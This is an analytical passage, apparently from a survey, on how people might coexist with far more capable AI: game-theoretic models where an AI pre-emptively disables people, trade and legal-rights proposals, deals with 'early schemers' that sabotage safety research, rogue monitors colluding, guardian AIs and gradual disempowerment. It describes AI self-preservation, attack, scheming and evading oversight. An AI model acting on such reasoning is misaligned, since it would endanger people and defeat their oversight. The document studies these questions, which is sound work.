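How much people would lose by waiting depends on how much narrower systems can do. AlphaFold changed biology although it can only predict the shapes of molecules. But the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances was general-purpose, and it succeeded by using a tool from algebraic number theory that a system trained only on geometry would not have learned. The Statement would not ban a model like that, because it prohibits only superintelligence. Somebody would still have to decide how much better such models could become before the prohibition applied.

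## Arrangements in which people share power or give it up

Governments might never agree on a prohibition, and an AI far more capable than people might not follow their instructions. Some writers have therefore asked how people could live with AI systems they don't command. People might trade with such systems, form a partnership with them or accept their protection. People might also gradually lose power to the systems without anyone planning it.

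### Trade as a reason for peace

Today the law treats an AI system as its owner's property. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this will push people and capable AI systems towards violent conflict. They have in mind systems of very roughly human ability whose goals partly conflict with their owners'. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain such a system, because a more obedient one could make better use of the same computers. The police and courts would side with the company. The AI therefore has reason to disable people before they disable it, and people who realise this have reason to strike first.

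Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning it tries to permanently disable the other, or leaves the other alone. In each cell of the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

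Several obvious remedies fail or work only in some cases. Threatening the AI with punishment adds nothing, because it already expects people to shut it down. A treaty not to attack is unenforceable, because after a successful attack the loser would have no court to sue in. A legal right not to be deleted works only for some payoffs. In one example, people who exploit an obedient AI give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to treat it better. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploiting the AI were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such gift would work, because any gift large enough to satisfy the AI would leave people with less than 3,000.

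Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then sell people a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side and is small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. An attack ends the game, but the two sides can trade as often as they like. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

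### When trade stops paying

This arithmetic assumes that the winner of a war earns nothing afterwards. If a victorious AI instead keeps earning something each round from what it has seized, trade takes far more rounds to become the better choice.

| What the AI earns per round after a victory | Rounds until trade overtakes attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 5,001 |
| 2.9 | 50,001 |
| 3 or more | Never |

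The arrangement therefore depends on how much more the AI earns with people than without them. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labour becomes worthless to AI, but they give a reason why it might keep some value. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour would lose $500 in fees if she spent half an hour preparing her own tax return. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. Similarly, an AI that can do everything better than people might still pay them to look after its server racks, so that it can use its chips for something it values more.

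The comparison holds only if supporting people doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI that is short of advanced chips can hire people without giving up any chips to keep them alive. But if it is short of energy, which people need to live, it would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve.

The AI also has to expect to need people for long enough that it gains more from trading than from attacking. If each round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last in which trade is worth anything, the AI can expect about 1,000 rounds, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than it would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would, in general, only increase the number of rounds required. That is true for very small discounts, but a discount of 0.1% per round has the same effect as the one-in-a-thousand chance, so attacking remains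 the better choice however many rounds there are.

Even when trade is profitable, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. With contract rights in place, an AI that expects people to trade should trade, and one that expects an attack should attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the relationship similarly, with one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to the AI in total and the other payoffs stay as they were. Trading is then the better choice as long as the AI thinks an attack by people is less than 50% likely. A more powerful AI would start a war on less suspicion. If it could win easily enough to get 4,000 instead of 1,000 even against people who were ready for it, it should trade only if it thinks an attack is less than 20% likely.

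*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that current development gives people and AI systems little reason to trust each other. Even developers can't read an AI system's aims, and the system has no reason to think that people are looking after its welfare and no recourse if they break their promises.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could expect to do without the other within a few years, whereas people have to fear that AI could do without them that soon.

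### What a peaceful bargain would leave people

A lasting peace could still be bad for people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI existed, because an AI can outbid them for land and energy without using force.

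In Mohseni's model, people have two kinds of leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them: the output it would lose without their help, and the damage they could do if bargaining broke down. They can stay as well off as before only if the two together exceed the share of resources this requires. Suppose they need 10%. An AI that could produce 95% as much without them would give up at most 5% for their help. If they could also destroy 8% of its potential output, their leverage would total 13%, which might be enough. But if its output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, the 8% would shrink to 0.8%, and their total of 5.8% would be too little.

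Mohseni accepts that AI may make resources so productive that people need a much smaller share. But an AI that gained nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them would still lose something by leaving them that smaller share. Salib and Goldstein largely agree, since they set aside systems that could defeat people without risk and do without their labour. They expect AI to stay below that level for a long time, while Mohseni assumes that AI will become independent as it improves.

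The benefits would also be uneven. If several groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. So a group has leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the only factory that makes a certain chip. Everyone else benefits only if the factory's owners choose to share what they gain.

Contracts don't require people to understand how their trading partner thinks, but someone has to be able to detect a breach. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, even if nobody knows how the AI designed it. But if a city pays an AI to report every weakness in its power grid, the AI could withhold one without anyone finding out. Salib and Goldstein suggest a safeguard that has the same problem. An AI would have rights only if it didn't use its wealth to become more capable of harming people.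 Inspectors would have to distinguish a laboratory that studies viruses to find cures from one that studies them to make weapons.

### Deals with early systems

Some researchers want to start bargaining much sooner, without waiting for new laws. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns systems that secretly pursue their own aims but have less than a 1% chance of gaining substantial control of the future. Such a system can expect its developer to replace it soon with a more capable one that may not share its aims, so a modest but fairly reliable payment could be the best offer available to it.

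Under the proposed deal, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and report any security holes it knows about. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for many years, until researchers had tools good enough to tell whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

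The AI's main problem is knowing whether to believe the offer. Developers routinely place models in invented situations to see how they behave, so a generous offer may look like another test. By default, the AI also forgets the negotiation when it ends, while the people keep what they learned. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* therefore argues for not lying to AI systems in some circumstances. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* says developers could mark genuine offers with a tag they never use in tests, and compensate a model they have deceived for the sake of safety. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that less depends on long-term promises. That seems sensible, though it excludes much of the help people would most want from an AI.

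At least one small trial has used real money. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who is in charge of model welfare at Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks it disliked, as an alternative to lying to the experimenters. Some versions of the offer included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Transformer reports that Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and that the researchers did donate $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering the chance to take its objection to Fish. The trial therefore supports giving models a way to object, but provides little evidence that payment influences them.

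Paying for confessions could also backfire. If a company offered $5,000 for every piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might learn to scheme and save the evidence to sell. It is also unclear who the other party to a deal is, since a promise made by one copy of a model in one conversation may not bind the same model in the next. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, but says it isn't clear how to make this work.

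Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the whole process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Opus 3 is still available to paying customers and now has a weekly essay newsletter.

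These are promises rather than deals, because Anthropic asked for nothing in return and the models cannot go to court if it breaks them. The promises could still make later offers more believable. Storing the weights costs little, and it gives a model that wants to survive slightly less reason to resist retirement.

### Symbiosis and two-way alignment

The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa hopes for a closer relationship between people and AI than trade. His paper *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* starts from the premise that people will not be able to control superintelligence as they wish, and proposes a field of study on what could still improve their chances of surviving and living well. In June 2025 he followed it with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which calls for people and AI systems to flourish together and protect each other's well-being. In *Intelligence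 Symbiosis Dialogue*, he rejects the relationship of master and servant. In January 2026 the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group, set up a chapter to promote these ideas.

Yamakawa's more concrete proposals appear in AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. AI systems would watch for rogue AIs and restrain them, as an immune system does with infections. A treaty would commit people and AIs to joint defence. Groups of people the AIs trust would help to lead a transition from government by people, through shared government, to government by AI. When asked what people could offer in return, Yamakawa answered that living societies have developed robustness and redundancy over a very long time, and that AIs could use them as a reference.

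This is a weak basis for mutual dependence. An AI that had studied how living societies survive disasters could apply the lesson and would then no longer need the people who taught it. In an online discussion of the manifesto, a reader who defended it conceded that coexistence need not be equal, and took it to imply that people should spend more on alignment and control.

Other authors argue that if people want AI systems to respect human interests, they should give those systems some assurance that people will respect theirs. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes legal personhood for AI, including inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computers it needs to exist. It argues that AI systems would keep to this agreement even without goodwill, partly because it would protect them from one another. That protection may well give AI systems a good reason to maintain courts, but not to let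 people use them. People would also give up a great deal at the start, because they could no longer lawfully switch off a system that owned the hardware it ran on.

The economist Jakub Growiec doubts that partnerships like these can last, because in past encounters large gaps in intelligence have not left the less intelligent side in control. People do decide what happens to chimpanzees, for example. But none of those cases involved a weaker side that built the stronger one and chose how to train it. People can't expect to keep control by default, given that record, but it's still an open question what careful design might achieve.

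Symbiosis doesn't require control, however, and biology has many lasting partnerships between unequal organisms. Mohseni finds that they survive either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker or because it controls the weaker partner's reproduction. Mitochondria, which supply energy to cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have lost most of their genes to their hosts. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Horses and mules worked for people for thousands of years, but most of those in America disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

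Mohseni's model also raises a problem for the proposed immune system. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave people 10% of their resources, while rogue ones leave nothing and use the difference to grow. If monitors catch half the rogues and confiscate half of their resources, the average penalty is 25%, and rogues die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, some will be rogue and let other rogues through. Once more than 60% of the systems are rogue, the average penalty falls below 10% and rogues take over. Monitors from outside the population would avoid this weakness but would have to be capable enough to do the job.

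When a partnership depends on the AI needing people, they have to know how well it would manage without them, though they don't have to follow its reasoning. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires people, as well as how capable the systems are.

### Guardians

An AI that neither needed nor feared people would treat them well only if it cared about them. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed deliberately building a guardian, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. Within 200 years it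 would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, and people would have until then to work out that AI's design.

Goertzel, an AI researcher, based the proposal on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably stop technology from advancing.
2. As it advances, small groups can do more and more damage with less skill and money.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor it and prevent disasters.
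4. A nanny is much easier to build than a far more intelligent AI that reliably brings about a good future.
5. A permanent or very long halt to new technology is undesirable.

The second premise has aged well, but the fourth looks weaker than it did in 2011. Goertzel expected the first human-level systems to have explicit goals that their designers could write down. He conceded that turning an AI into a nanny might be much harder if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it represented things, as the designers of today's language models do.

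Geoffrey Hinton made a related proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he said that AI agents will try to stay alive and gain more control, and that developers should give them something like a mother's care for her child. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He called a mother controlled by her baby the only model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. That would be a limited exception to Growiec's rule, since a crying baby can get its mother out of bed but can't make her move house or stop her from vaccinating it. Maternal care evolved over millions of years, and Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build it into a machine.

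By 2026 Geoffrey Hinton had added that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue AIs, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. A slide in his talk said these AIs would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential".

Mohseni estimates how much a guardian AI would have to care about people. In the model, α is the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 for none to 1 for caring about nothing else. If the AI doesn't need people at all, they can be better off than before AI only if α is at least κ*x*/(κ*x* + *b*), where κ is how much the AI can achieve for its own goal with all the resources, *x* is the share of resources people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. If *x* is 10%, α must be at least 0.61 when κ is 10 and at least 0.94 when κ is 100. Moderate concern for people would therefore stop being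 enough as the AI became more capable. This assumes the AI always has a use for more resources, and one with a goal it could finish would need to care much less. The exact figures also depend on how one measures the two kinds of benefit.

### Consent without understanding

People can't meaningfully agree to each of a guardian's decisions if they can't follow its reasons, but they might agree to having a guardian. A patient consents to an operation without knowing what every cut is for. She knows what the surgeon is trying to do and roughly how long it will take, and other surgeons can examine the result. A child doesn't consent to a guardian. The law makes up for this by letting a court remove a bad one, and by ending the guardianship when the child grows up and can judge it for herself.

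An AI guardian might have no court supervising it. Goertzel's nanny would have a fixed term, but at 200 years it would outlast everyone who had agreed to it. Power would then pass to an even more intelligent AI rather than back to people. Hinton's version has no term. He wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to TechCentral.ie (2026), because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. He presumably thinks they couldn't fire a superintelligence anyway, but his proposal deliberately leaves them no way to withdraw.

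Instead of requiring consent, Goertzel would give the AI nanny a strong inhibition against any action that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The nanny might, for example, plan to close every laboratory working on a certain bacterium, for reasons no biologist can follow. If "knew about it" means only that people knew of the closures, most might object, and the nanny would have to allow a danger it could foresee. If it means that they also understood the reasons, the nanny would be acting on extrapolated preferences, which people couldn't check.

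Later approval isn't much better evidence, because a guardian that ran the schools for a century could bring up a population that was grateful for whatever it had done. People would therefore have to settle most of their doubts about its aims before they handed over power. They could do without knowing how it reached its decisions if they had very good grounds to trust those aims. Those grounds would have to come from interpretability and from its behaviour in tests, and current models already behave differently when they recognise a test.

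### Losing power without handing it over

People could also end up under the rule of AI without making a contract or choosing a guardian. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI tried to seize power. The paper argues that there are two reasons why economies, cultures and states mostly serve people. First, people steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Second, these institutions need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to take part. This second safeguard is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

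A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because someone pays her for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI did most of the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

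Competition would drive the change, because a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would be slower than its rivals. Employers must pay people a minimum wage and contribute to their social security, but they have few such obligations for an AI system. Students who expected AI to take over a profession would stop training for it, which would make employers turn to AI even sooner.

The effects would then spread to government and culture. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens' work less, and so have less reason to listen to them. AI would also give it new ways to influence what they think. As AI took over more art, news and companionship, culture would depend less on what people make for one another. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could pay for campaigns against any law that would slow them down, so people could not simply use the state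 to rescue the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might have more than ever but less and less say in what the economy is for, as more of it serves AI operations that mean nothing to them. Or they might be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them, even as total output soared. They think making each AI system loyal to its owner wouldn't prevent either outcome. A company's loyal AI would help it replace its workers, which the company would do because its competitors were doing the same.

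*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. AI development needs factories, power stations and investors, and a country full of angry unemployed voters might not keep providing them. The loss of influence would have to be gradual enough to avoid a revolt but fast enough to finish before people organised against it.

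Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political power and governments protect their pensions. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old too, and the state still depends on those workers. Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without much labour from citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one and saved much of the income for its people. Several other oil states have never had to give their citizens much say in government. Having strong institutions beforehand seems to help, which is a reason to strengthen them while people still have leverage.

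The evidence from 2026 supports the early steps of the argument much better than the later ones. In Utah's acne pilot and with Meta's agent Muse, people are handing over decisions because it is convenient or cheap, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But they can still take those decisions back, so neither case shows people losing influence over an institution. A better test would be whether labour's share of income falls for years, and whether governments come to rely more on taxes on AI than on wages.

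Gradual transfer requires less understanding than any of the other arrangements, because people would have no promise to check for breaches and no appointed guardian whose aims they had to trust. Even a clear warning in the statistics might not provoke much resistance, since voters seldom demand an end to something that is making them richer. Labour's share of income, for example, could fall for a decade while most people's living standards rose.
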